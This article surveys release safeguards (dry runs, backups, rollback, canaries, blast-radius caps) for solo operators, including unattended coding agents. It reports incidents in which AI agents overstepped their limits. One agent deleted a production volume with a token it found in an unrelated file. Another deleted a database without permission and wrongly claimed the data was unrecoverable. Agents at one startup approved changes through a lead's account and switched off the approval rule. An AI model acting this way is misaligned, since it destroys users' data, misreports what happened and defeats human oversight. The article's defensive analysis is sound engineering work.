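# Release practices that reduce risk for a solo operator: staged rollout, dry runs, backups and rollback plans

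## What can release practices do when no one else is present?

Release practices are the routines engineers follow when they change a live computer system. Engineers preview the change, back up the data, prepare a way to undo the change, and release the new version to a few users before everyone else. These routines exist because changes cause a good share of failures, though estimates of that share differ. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's guide to running large services, attributes most of the company's incidents to changes. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, attributes to them 17% of the nearly 1,000 material incidents that firms reported to the regulator in 2019.

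Some safeguards need a second person, such as a colleague who reads a change before it goes live. A solo operator, meaning any person or software agent that plans, makes and checks a change alone, has to work without them. Examples include the owner of a small web shop updating its database and a coding agent running a task unattended. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring the state of an agent's work, points out that such an agent runs its own commands without review and may break a live system before its user notices.

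Five practices remain open to an operator in that position.

- A dry run is a mode that reports what a command would change without changing it. The operator reads the report and then decides whether to run the command for real.
- A backup is a copy kept so that the loss of the original does not destroy it too, which is more than a snapshot offers (a copy of a system's state at one moment, often on the same storage as the original). A restore test, in which the operator rebuilds the data in a separate place and compares it with the original, shows whether the backup works.
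- Rollback returns a system to its earlier version or state after a change. Where nothing can undo an effect directly, the operator needs a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets the effect, such as a refund for a payment.
- A staged rollout gives a change first to a small part of a service, the canary, for a limited time. The operator compares the canary with the rest and widens the rollout only if the canary does no worse.
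- A limit on blast radius restricts everything that one action, if wrong, could damage. A tool that refuses to delete more than 500 records at once is one example, and a login that reaches only one database is another.

### How a language-model agent acts

A language model only produces text. The harness makes it an operator: this is the software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and sets its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user. Bolin notes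 that one turn could contain hundreds of tool calls.

The model therefore receives information about a command's effects only from what the harness returns. If a command destroys something and prints nothing, the model has no sign of the damage unless it checks.

The owner of a system can also set limits in the harness. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), Codex has a sandbox mode, which limits what a command can reach, and a separate approval policy, which determines which actions wait for confirmation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, likewise has permission rules and a separate sandbox. When nobody is there to confirm actions, an approval policy can only block or allow them, while the sandbox works as before. However, Bolin says that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their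 own limits.

### Which safeguards survive the test?

The difference between an approval policy and a sandbox suggests a test for any operational practice: would it still reduce expected loss (the average damage per change, over many changes) if no other person ever saw it? A practice can fail this test and still be excellent in a team.

Two-person review fails almost by definition for a solo operator, because its value comes from a reader who did not write the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how approvals can still be recorded without such a reader. At Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead, all 263 changes that entered the main code over two weeks in October 2026 (excluding those from an automated update bot) had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by a coding agent through the lead's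 account. In some approvals of this kind the agent relayed Manji's decision, and in others it made the decision itself, but the two can't be told apart from the records. Whether or not the agent intended it, any approval that involved no checking would be faked compliance, meaning that a practice is claimed, or performed in form only, and the risk stays the same.

Without a reviewer, a solo operator can still test a change against something outside its own text, such as real data or boundary values. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews mattered when they ran such tests.

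A second agent can stand in for the second person only if the first agent cannot act without it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) scores how much each participant in an agent system controls, and an outcome that needs two participants counts half for each. The main Codex agent's score stayed the same however many helper agents it started, because each helper could also act alone. In Gemini, a compulsory model reviewer cut the acting agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468. Such a reviewer constrains the agent but can still be wrong. *LoopSkill* (2026) builds a reviewer of this kind, which can inspect and decide but not edit, and presents it as a gate without claiming that it provides statistically independent human judgement. A model reviewer is probably best treated as another of the solo operator's tools, useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of whoever wrote the change.

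Change boards, the committees that approve changes before release, also fail for a solo operator, and their value inside organisations is disputed. The FCA found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on how organisations deliver software, reports no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. But the FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents from change, although this is only a correlation and better-run firms may simply be more likely to have older arrangements. DORA still sees a role for boards in coordinating teams, which does not apply to a solo operator.

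Separation of duties requires that someone other than the author approve a change, so that no individual controls the whole process. Small offices have long struggled with this rule, but official advice to them still calls for a second person. The Massachusetts Comptroller's Office's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* asks for at least two sets of eyes. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules* says that if an organization is too small to divide the work, someone must monitor or oversee it.

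A solo operator can still use one part of separation of duties, the separate login. At Bashi AI, the account agents used to approve changes could also switch off the rule requiring approval, and agents repeatedly used it to do so before October. An everyday login without such powers reduces the damage a wrong command can do, even when nobody is watching.

Change windows, the set hours in which changes may go live, have mixed value for a solo operator. Releasing at a quiet hour exposes fewer users to a fault, but a window's other benefit, letting colleagues know when to stand by, doesn't apply. Google also warns that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so an off-peak release is unlikely to trigger them.

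All five release practices can work for an operator who is alone, though some depend on certain conditions. Backups and caps protect data without a second person checking, and so does rollback once the operator has noticed the fault. A dry run reduces loss only if the operator reads its output properly, and a canary does so only if the service has enough users to reveal a fault.

### What each practice acts on

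A simple model shows where the reduction comes from:

expected loss = chance of a wrong change × amount exposed × share that cannot be recovered

A dry run lowers the chance of making a wrong change, staged rollouts and caps limit how much a wrong change can affect, and backups and rollback reduce the share of the affected material that cannot be recovered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' work and which controls address them, makes a similar distinction between enforcement, which constrains an action before it occurs, and isolation, rollback and compensation, which deal with its effects afterwards.

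For example, an operator might change a table of 10,000 records, with a 2% chance of an error that ruins every record the change touches. The operator then adds a dry run that catches half the errors, a cap of 500 records, and a backup that restores the data nine times in ten.

| Safeguards in place | Chance of a wrong change | Records exposed | Share not recovered | Expected records lost per change |
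|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10,000 | 100% | 200 |
| Dry run | 1% | 10,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Dry run and cap | 1% | 500 | 100% | 5 |
| Dry run, cap and backup | 1% | 500 | 10% | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. In the FCA's sample of over a million changes, 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, though those figures count incidents of every kind, not just lost records. The nearest measured parallel for a dry run that catches half the errors comes from a different kind of check. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested automatic checks on 9,930 shell commands before they ran. The two simplest, which checked syntax and whether the program exists, caught half of all errors without a false alarm. The errors they caught were invalid commands. Both checks would pass a valid command aimed at the wrong table, which is the kind of error a dry run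 is meant to expose.

The average loss of half a record per change comes from rare but large losses. With all three safeguards in place, the operator loses 500 records in one change out of 1,000 and nothing in the rest. With none, the operator loses all 10,000 records in about one change out of 50. Expected losses also add up over many changes, so an agent that makes 200 changes with all three safeguards has an expected total loss of 100 records.

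The cap cuts the damage by a factor of twenty only if someone or something stops the job after the first bad batch, or if the correct change was small and the cap blocks a command that would have changed far more records than intended. If the job requires changing all 10,000 records, the operator needs 20 batches of 500, and a faulty command that runs through all 20 does the same damage as it would without the cap.

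More important, the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An operator who has the wrong database in mind can both misread the dry run and back up the wrong data. The backup then doesn't reduce the risk, and the figure in the last line of the table is too low.

In experiments on agents, safeguards of this type have greatly reduced damage. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, had a language model propose repairs to failing services, simulated each repair to estimate its blast radius, and ran only the low-risk ones automatically. Collateral damage fell from 25.6% under direct execution to 5.2%. Their system passed high-risk repairs to a human, so an agent working alone could not count on the same result unless it left those repairs undone.

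### Mechanical steps and judgement steps

Each practice combines mechanical steps, which work the same whoever performs them, with judgement steps, which depend on someone reading a result correctly. Copying a volume is mechanical, while reviewing a dry run takes judgement. This distinction was made for this survey and does not come from the literature, though *LoopSkill* makes a compatible point about review. It says that tying an approval to the exact file under review prevents version mix-ups but not errors of judgement.

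| Practice | Mechanical step | Judgement step |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Run the command in its preview mode | See that the listed changes are not the intended ones |
| Backup | Copy the data to separate storage | Choose what to copy, and decide whether restored data is right |
| Rollback | Reinstate the earlier version | Recognise that the change has failed and that going back is safe |
| Staged rollout | Send a small share of traffic to the new version | Choose what to measure and how much worse is too much |
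| Limit on blast radius | Refuse anything over the limit | Set the limit, and leave it alone when it gets in the way |

Backups can work even when an agent misjudges what they can restore. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, without permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts that the agent told Lemkin the data could not be restored, but stored checkpoints later reversed the deletion.

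An operator can make some decisions ahead of time by writing them into code. *Implement change*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends starting with a manual procedure that works and then implementing it in code. Avinash Rajeev of PwC, interviewed by IT Brew, would leave critical tasks such as database updates to a fixed script that also writes an "undo file" describing the original state. Whoever writes such a script exercises judgement once, and every later run repeats that judgement, including any mistakes. Manji reports that a merge script recorded four changes as having passed their tests when they had not, because it read a summary status instead of the result of the required test.

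A canary needs users, which no script can supply. Google cautions that when queries are diverse, stopping a canary after a handful of them gives no useful signal. A database job that one person runs once a month has no stream of queries at all. The operator can still limit exposure by running the job in batches, but has to inspect each batch because no traffic will reveal a fault.

A dry run helps only if someone checks the preview. When an agent works alone, the harness returns the preview to the same model that wrote the command. If the command is wrong because the model misunderstood the task, the preview may well look correct to that model.

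## What does a dry run show, and what does it miss?

After a dry run, the real command may still do something the preview didn't list, or the operator may overlook a problem the preview did show. The first risk depends largely on how the tool produces the preview. Some tools only print what they would do, while others make the whole change on a copy and report the result.

### Five kinds of dry run

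The simplest kind of dry run prints a list of intended actions. For example, rsync is a Unix program that copies files between folders or machines. With the `--dry-run` option, it compares the two sides as usual and lists the files it would copy or delete, but leaves them alone. Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026) cite rsync as an example in *LARA-HPC*, which describes a system for preparing supercomputer jobs with an agent. They value dry runs because the program's own logic does the checking, which exposes errors that reading the command would miss. An operator who wants one folder to match another, but swaps the two by mistake, will see files they meant to keep listed for deletion.

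PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has a similar option called `-WhatIf`, but its accuracy depends on whoever wrote each command. They have to mark every step that changes something so that PowerShell can describe the step and skip it. If a script offers the option but leaves a step unmarked, that step runs for real during the preview. The same can happen when a script calls an outside program.

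Terraform creates servers, databases and networks from descriptions that operators write in text files, and it records the objects it manages in a state file. *terraform plan command*, a manual page from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, describes the three steps that planning takes by default. Terraform reads the current condition of the objects it already manages, compares the text files with the recorded state, and proposes changes that would make the objects match the files. The operator gets a list of objects to create, change or destroy, with a count of each. Some details, such as a new server's network address, don't exist until the object does, and the examples in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* mark these "known after apply".

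kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes (which runs software across a group of machines), can ask the real server to validate a change. In a server-side dry run, the server checks the operator's permissions, fills in default values and applies its rules, then discards the result without saving it. This catches changes that the server would refuse. But after a real change, other programs in the group act on what the server saved, for example by starting new copies of the software. The dry run ends before that point, so it will usually accept a request to run a version of the software that doesn't exist.

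A database can go further by performing the change and then cancelling it. A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. The operator opens one, runs the update, checks how many rows changed and what they now contain, and cancels. The row count is exact for that moment because the database actually made the change. However, in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, cancelling doesn't reset the counters that hand out ID numbers, and any rule set to run only when the transaction completes never runs. MySQL, another common database, makes most changes to table structure permanent immediately, so it can't preview them this way. An open transaction also locks the rows it has changed, so an agent that spends a minute reading the result may hold up a live service for that minute.

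In the most faithful kind of dry run, the operator runs the command on a copy of the system, inspects the result and deletes the copy. This shows the effects of every script the command calls, but only to the extent that the copy resembles the original. For example, a test database with a hundredth of the data won't show that an update takes six hours on the full one.

### Why a preview can be wrong

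A dry run can mislead when the tool runs different code in preview mode. For example, a cleanup script might count old orders with one query for its preview and delete them with another. The queries may match at first, but a later edit might change only the one used for deletion. A safer script builds the list of orders once, then either prints that list or deletes exactly what is on it. This matters for coding agents because they often write their own scripts and may add a preview mode.

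A dry run also misses effects that the tool cannot model. Terraform can run "provisioners", scripts or other operations that prepare an object after Terraform has created it. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* warns that Terraform cannot predictably model what they do. OpenTofu's *Provisioners*, from the open-source project that split off from Terraform, explains that this is because a provisioner can in principle take any action. Applying a plan that lists only a new server could therefore also run a script that deletes files elsewhere.

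A preview also goes wrong when the tool's information is stale or missing. With an empty state file, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it is already running. Operators can speed up planning by skipping the step in which Terraform first reads the real objects, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

Finally, the system may change after the preview. HashiCorp warns of this with plans an operator generates only to look at, and advises rechecking the final plan before applying it.

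### What a saved plan guarantees

By default, Terraform's `apply` command makes a fresh plan and prompts for approval, so the new plan may differ from one the operator read ten minutes earlier. An operator who wants to run exactly what they read can save the plan to a file and apply that file. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that the file contains the final decisions about which actions to take. The file also contains a copy of the configuration, so later edits to the text files don't affect what is applied.

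Terraform also checks whether the saved plan is out of date. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, describes how. Each version of the state file has a "lineage", an identifier fixed when the series of versions began, and a "serial", a number that rises with each new version. The saved plan records both. When the operator applies the plan, Terraform compares these values with those in the latest state file and stops if they don't match.

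This check compares the plan with Terraform's own records, which can lag behind the real system. If someone deletes a server through the cloud provider's website after the operator saves the plan, the serial stays the same and Terraform goes ahead until a step fails, by which point it may have made half the changes. Provisioners can still run any command, and the operator still can't see the values marked "known after apply".

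Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for approval, as HashiCorp notes, so any review has to happen beforehand. Part of that review can be automated. Terraform can export a saved plan in a structured format that lists the action for each object, and a short script can reject any plan that contains a deletion. An agent working alone could run this script every time, and it would work even if the model didn't understand the plan.

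### Changes between the check and the write

Engineers have long known that the gap between check and use can cause errors. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much damage this gap does when language-model agents propose the writes. They built sixteen operations in PostgreSQL, such as releasing a data snapshot, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. After the agent read a record and proposed a write, a second program changed something. In some trials the change made the write unsafe, for example because the data had since failed validation. In others the change was harmless, such as an updated audit entry.

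A separate check just before the write gave no protection when the second program acted between the check and the write. In those trials, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. With ordinary timing, at most 0.2% of writes made after a separate check were unsafe, because the check and the write together usually took less than a millisecond and other programs rarely acted between them. By comparison, 66.0% of unchecked writes were unsafe in one deliberately busy test where the agent paused for 0.3 seconds before acting.

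This suggests that, for a lone operator, the timing of a check matters about as much as its content. If a model takes several seconds to process a preview, other programs have at least as long to interfere as they had in the busy test. An operator who works alone still faces this interference, because customers place orders and scheduled jobs run.

The safest arrangement puts the condition inside the write. Instead of checking that a snapshot is valid and then releasing it, the operator sends one statement that releases the snapshot only if it is still valid. If validation has failed in the meantime, the statement changes nothing. Zheng and colleagues compared this condition guard with two blunter ones:

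- A guard that refused the write if anything in the system had changed blocked all of the harmless cases.
- A guard that refused it if the record's version number had changed blocked 80% of them.
- The condition guard blocked none of them.

None of these guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared in advance. But the condition guard let through all five hazards that its conditions left out, including an approval that had expired since the agent read it. This guard can only catch hazards that the person writing the conditions thought of. Terraform's check on saved plans works like the version guard, so it too will reject a plan because of a harmless change.

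The version guard let no unsafe writes through when the harness recorded the version number, but when the model had to repeat the number, 4.9% of its decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, one of the small open models in the experiment, gave a different number from the one it had seen. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number far more reliably, so the problem may be minor for stronger models, but having the harness record it takes almost no extra effort.

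Refusing a write may not stop an agent from trying again. When agents were told only that the version had changed, they repeated the unsafe write after 48.2% of refusals. That share fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

Edits to files have the same weakness. Althoubi tested 640 edits to Python files and found that edits specifying lines by number silently corrupted 99.1% of files if the text had moved by one line since the agent read it. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never silently corrupted a file. If the text had changed, they failed with an error the agent could act on.

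### Checking a command's text

Some checks don't need a preview. Althoubi started with checks on a command's syntax and on whether the program exists, then added a third that compares each option in the command with the options in the program's help text. Together, the three checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands, wrongly stopped 10.0% of valid ones, and took about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

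All 198 false alarms came from the third check, which had failed to find a genuine option in the help text. When Althoubi made it ignore the most ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

The method would probably perform worse in practice than these figures suggest. Four out of five commands in the benchmark were invalid, and Althoubi produced them by altering valid ones. A working agent presumably makes far fewer such errors. The only sample from a real model, 42 commands from a version of Claude, contained none. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the full set of checks would stop about 48 of the 50 invalid ones and 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about two-thirds of the commands it stopped would be valid. Althoubi therefore recommends that the first two checks block a command and the third only give a warning.

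More important, a valid command may be harmful even if nothing in its text suggests so. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleanup steps a project's own files define. It deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built a system called CAPER that judges a command by its effects. It works in five steps:

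1. The agent proposes a command, and CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's files.
2. The command runs inside the container with the network switched off, while CAPER records which files it reads and changes and which connections it attempts.
3. CAPER reduces the record to a short report, typically about 1 kilobyte instead of more than 60.
4. A second language model reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow it.
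5. If it allows the command, the container stays as the command left it. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command runs only once, and its result is the one the second model has just judged. CAPER therefore has no separate code path for previews, and no gap between preview and execution in which the files could change.

The researchers built a test of 102 dangerous tasks, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Each task has a twin in which the tool is harmless. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% under the best of six existing systems and 7.8% under CAPER. On a broader set of 682 tasks, CAPER reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%.

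They also varied what the second model could see, which separates the value of the preview from the value of having a second model:

| What the second model sees | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in the container | 7.8% | 1.0% |

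A model that only predicts the effects can keep harm low, but it does this by also refusing most harmless work. Prediction and observation differ in harm by four tasks, which may be chance because each system ran each task once. The difference in wrongly blocked tasks is far too large to be chance.

A good preview didn't make up for using a less capable model as the judge. Adding the observed effects sharply reduced that model's false alarms, but harm went from 25.5% to 33.3%. The difference is only eight tasks, so it is safer to conclude that harm didn't fall than that it rose.

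YoloFS, the system with the 35.3% harm rate, comes closest to an agent working alone. It shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo the bad ones. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. So an agent can catch many of its own mistakes from an accurate report, but in this test it missed about a third.

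CAPER's guarantees cover only what happens inside its container. It can't undo a message sent to another service, which is why the network stays off. A command whose behaviour depends on the time or on chance may also act differently on a later run. Commands that manage cloud systems do nearly all their work over the network, so a command to delete a cloud database would fail to connect from CAPER's container. The report would show the attempt but not what the command would have deleted.

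### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Such a command destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data engineers, on 26 February 2026. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes a longer chain of events. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds details.

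Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform configuration that already ran the course platform, although the agent advised him to keep the two separate. He had recently changed laptops, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

The first preview was a good warning because it listed about a hundred objects to create, when Grigorev expected five or six. But he had let the agent run commands without asking permission, and it was already applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. When he stopped it and asked why, the agent correctly answered that Terraform was operating as if nothing existed yet. By then Terraform had created some duplicates of the live system.

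Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to the archive that contained it. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one describing the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, saying this was simpler than removing objects one at a time. That reasoning would have been sound before the swap. Grigorev thought the proposal made sense and let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network and servers around it. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later.

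Neither of Grigorev's accounts mentions anyone reading a preview of the deletion. Terraform normally shows one, warns "There is no undo", and waits for the operator to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline attributes the loss to an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

Reading the first preview carefully before running anything would have prevented the whole sequence, because there would have been no duplicates to clean up.

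A careful reading of the second would probably have prevented the deletion too, but the mistake would have been harder to spot. Terraform had created the duplicates from the same configuration as the live platform, so both sets of objects would have had the same names in the plan, and a reader expecting duplicates could have seen nothing wrong. The number of objects was a better clue than their names. The plan would have listed the entire platform, when only a few duplicates should have remained because the first run had stopped early and the agent had already deleted many of them.

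A saved plan would have helped only if the agent had made it before unpacking the archive. The old state file almost certainly had a different lineage, so Terraform would have rejected the plan as stale. If the agent had made the plan afterward, it would have matched the state file and Terraform would have applied it.

Grigorev now reviews every plan himself and runs the commands by hand. An unattended agent has no second person to do this, so it would need a comparison that doesn't rely on the state file. Amazon records when many kinds of object were created, and all the duplicates dated from that evening. A script could have checked the identifiers in the deletion plan against a list of objects created since ten o'clock, and stopped at the first one that was older.

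## When does a backup taken before a change save the data?

A backup taken before a change saves the data only if the mistake can't destroy the backup too, and if the operator can rebuild the data from it. The command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its automated snapshots. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, note that the data was recovered from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally, where the agent couldn't reach it.

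### What each kind of copy survives

People call several kinds of copy a backup, though they protect against different failures.

A snapshot takes seconds because the storage system copies almost nothing at first. When a program later changes a block of data, the system keeps the old version too, a method called copy-on-write. The snapshot and the live data share every block that hasn't changed, so a disk failure destroys both.

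A replica is a second running copy of a database that receives each change from the main one, usually within seconds. It can take over if the main machine breaks down, but it does not protect against a wrong command, such as a mistaken deletion, because the replica receives that change too.

A change log lists every change to a database in order. PostgreSQL's is called the write-ahead log, and MySQL's is called the binary log. Servers usually discard old entries, so the log is rarely enough by itself. But an operator who also has an earlier full copy can restore it, then replay the log up to just before the mistake.

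A common backup is a dump stored on another machine or with another provider. A dump is a file that the database program can use to rebuild the tables.

| Copy | Wrong deletion inside the database | Disk failure | Deletion of the whole disk with the operator's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on the same disk | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Replica on another machine | Loses the same data | Survives | Survives unless the login is used on it too |
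| Change log on the same disk | Survives, but needs an earlier full copy | Lost | Lost |
| Backup elsewhere, same login | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the login is used on it too |
| Backup elsewhere, separate login | Survives | Survives | Survives |

### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the latest moment to which an operator can restore the data. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again.

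For example, a shop takes 200 orders an hour. The operator takes a snapshot at 12:00, runs a faulty update at 12:45 and notices the damage at 13:00. Restoring the snapshot returns the shop's data to its 12:00 state and loses the 200 orders placed since then.

With a change log, the operator can restore the snapshot and replay the changes up to 12:45, which brings back the first 150 orders. In MySQL, the operator can then recover the 50 orders placed after the mistake by skipping the faulty statement and replaying the rest of the log. PostgreSQL's replay can stop at a chosen moment but can't skip a statement, so the operator would copy those 50 orders out of the damaged database before restoring the snapshot.

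Even without a log, a snapshot at 12:44 would have put only about 53 orders at risk, which is the advantage of making a copy immediately before a change instead of relying on last night's backup. That advantage shrinks if nobody notices the fault for a day, because by then customers have placed thousands of new orders. In that case, the operator would do better to restore the snapshot into a separate database and copy back only the damaged records.

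Downtime during recovery can do more harm than the lost data. If the shop has to close for three hours to restore the database, it misses about 600 orders. Restoring the database also doesn't undo emails or payments the shop has already sent.

### GitLab's database loss in 2017

On 31 January 2017, an engineer deleted the main database of GitLab.com, a site that hosts software projects. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why three of the company's four ways to recover the data were useless.

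That evening, heavy load broke the link between the main database and its replica. The load came partly from spam and partly from a job that was deleting an employee's account, which GitLab had scheduled by accident after a troll reported the employee for abuse. The main server had already discarded log entries that the replica still needed, and GitLab kept no archive of them, so the engineers had to empty the replica's data folder and copy the whole database again.

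They emptied the folder, but the copying program hung without showing the cause. At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that leftover files were in the way and tried to empty the folder again, but mistakenly ran the command on the main server. The engineer stopped it after a second or two. By then only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first notice of the outage (GitLab, 2017).

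The engineers then went through their options:

- The replica was empty because they had just wiped it.
- The storage for the daily dumps was empty too. GitLab ran version 9.2 of the dump program against version 9.6 of the database, so the program stopped with an error. It sent the errors by email, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked a required signature.
- Nobody had switched on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because staff assumed the other methods were enough.
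- The daily snapshot that GitLab used to fill its test system had worked, but it was almost 24 hours old.

An engineer happened to take an extra snapshot by hand at 17:20, about six hours before the deletion, to prepare a load test. GitLab restored the database from that copy. The copying alone took around 18 hours because the test system ran on cheap, slow disks. GitLab strips webhooks (settings that notify other services of events) from its test data, so the engineers had to recover those separately from the original snapshot.

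GitLab lost about six hours of changes, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere.

GitLab had a team of engineers, but none of them was responsible for testing the backups. Trying to restore a daily dump even once would have shown that no usable dump existed.

### What a restore test must compare

A solo operator can carry out a restore test in five steps:

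1. When making the backup, record the number of rows in each important table, the time of the newest record, and a checksum, a short value computed from the contents that changes if they do.
2. Restore the backup into an empty database somewhere else.
3. Compute the same figures there and compare them with the recorded ones.
4. Start the application on the restored data and try something ordinary, such as opening an order.
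5. Note how long the restoration took.

The test needs recorded figures because the live database will have changed by then. The figures should describe the same moment as the backup, which usually means computing them inside the transaction that produces the dump. An empty backup will fail the row count check, and a damaged one will fail the checksum. The time of the newest record gives the recovery point, and the last step gives the recovery time.

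Comparing only the main tables isn't enough. A count of projects and comments would not have revealed that GitLab's test copy had no webhooks. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, one scripted mistake created a new administrator account. Restoring a dump of the application's data on MySQL and MariaDB left that account in place, because the dump contained no accounts. An operator recovering from an agent's mistake should also compare the list of accounts and their permissions.

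Once someone has scripted these steps, an agent can run them before every risky change. Choosing which tables and settings to compare still takes judgement.

### The PocketOS deletion

Sound backups can also be lost. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to handle reservations and payments. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

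In Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, founder Jer Crane says the agent was working on a routine task in his company's test environment when a login failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

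Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could delete anything else. It gave access to everything in Crane's account, as Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway would have held a deletion made on its website for 48 hours so that the customer could cancel it, but it carried out deletion requests from programs immediately.

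Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same request removed them. According to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise, the latest backup he could recover was three months old.

Early reports treated the loss as permanent. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, called it a "full data-loss event". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

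These reports were soon out of date, because on 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry also notes the recovery. The data loss was therefore temporary, but PocketOS and its customers still went through a long outage. We have mainly Railway's word that the recovery was complete, since none of these accounts describes anyone checking the restored records against the originals.

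Kaya and colleagues attribute the recovery to Railway's own backups. Abdelwahab mentions off-site "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for every customer, though he doesn't say which copy its staff used.

PocketOS couldn't have counted on being rescued. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through a program was immediate and permanent. Some time after the PocketOS recovery, docrocket-mad reported deleting live tables by mistake in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups, so docrocket-mad asked for the disaster backups instead.

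Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, regardless of how they are requested, and also delays deleting backups. But Railway's *Backups* still listed two limits in December 2026: wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and customers can restore a backup only into the same project and environment.

### A separate place and a separate login

Moving the backups to a second volume at Railway would have protected PocketOS from this request, but another request with the same token could have deleted that volume too.

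A safer arrangement is to send each dump to storage at another provider, using a login that can add files but can't delete or overwrite them. The operator keeps the login with delete permission where the agent can't read it. If a scheduled job on another machine makes the dump, the agent doesn't need either login.

Railway recommends protecting live PostgreSQL databases with three layers: volume backups, its own service for replaying the change log, and dumps. It says customers fully control the dumps and can test them with little effort. The change log archive is stored separately from the volume, but a single login may still give access to both. Railway explains that on a service with one database server, switching off log replay includes deleting the archive unless the customer removes that step.

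### When one mistake defeats every copy

Multiplying the chances that each copy fails gives the chance of losing them all only if the copies fail independently. For example, if an operator has three independent copies, and each has a 10% chance of being unusable when needed, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

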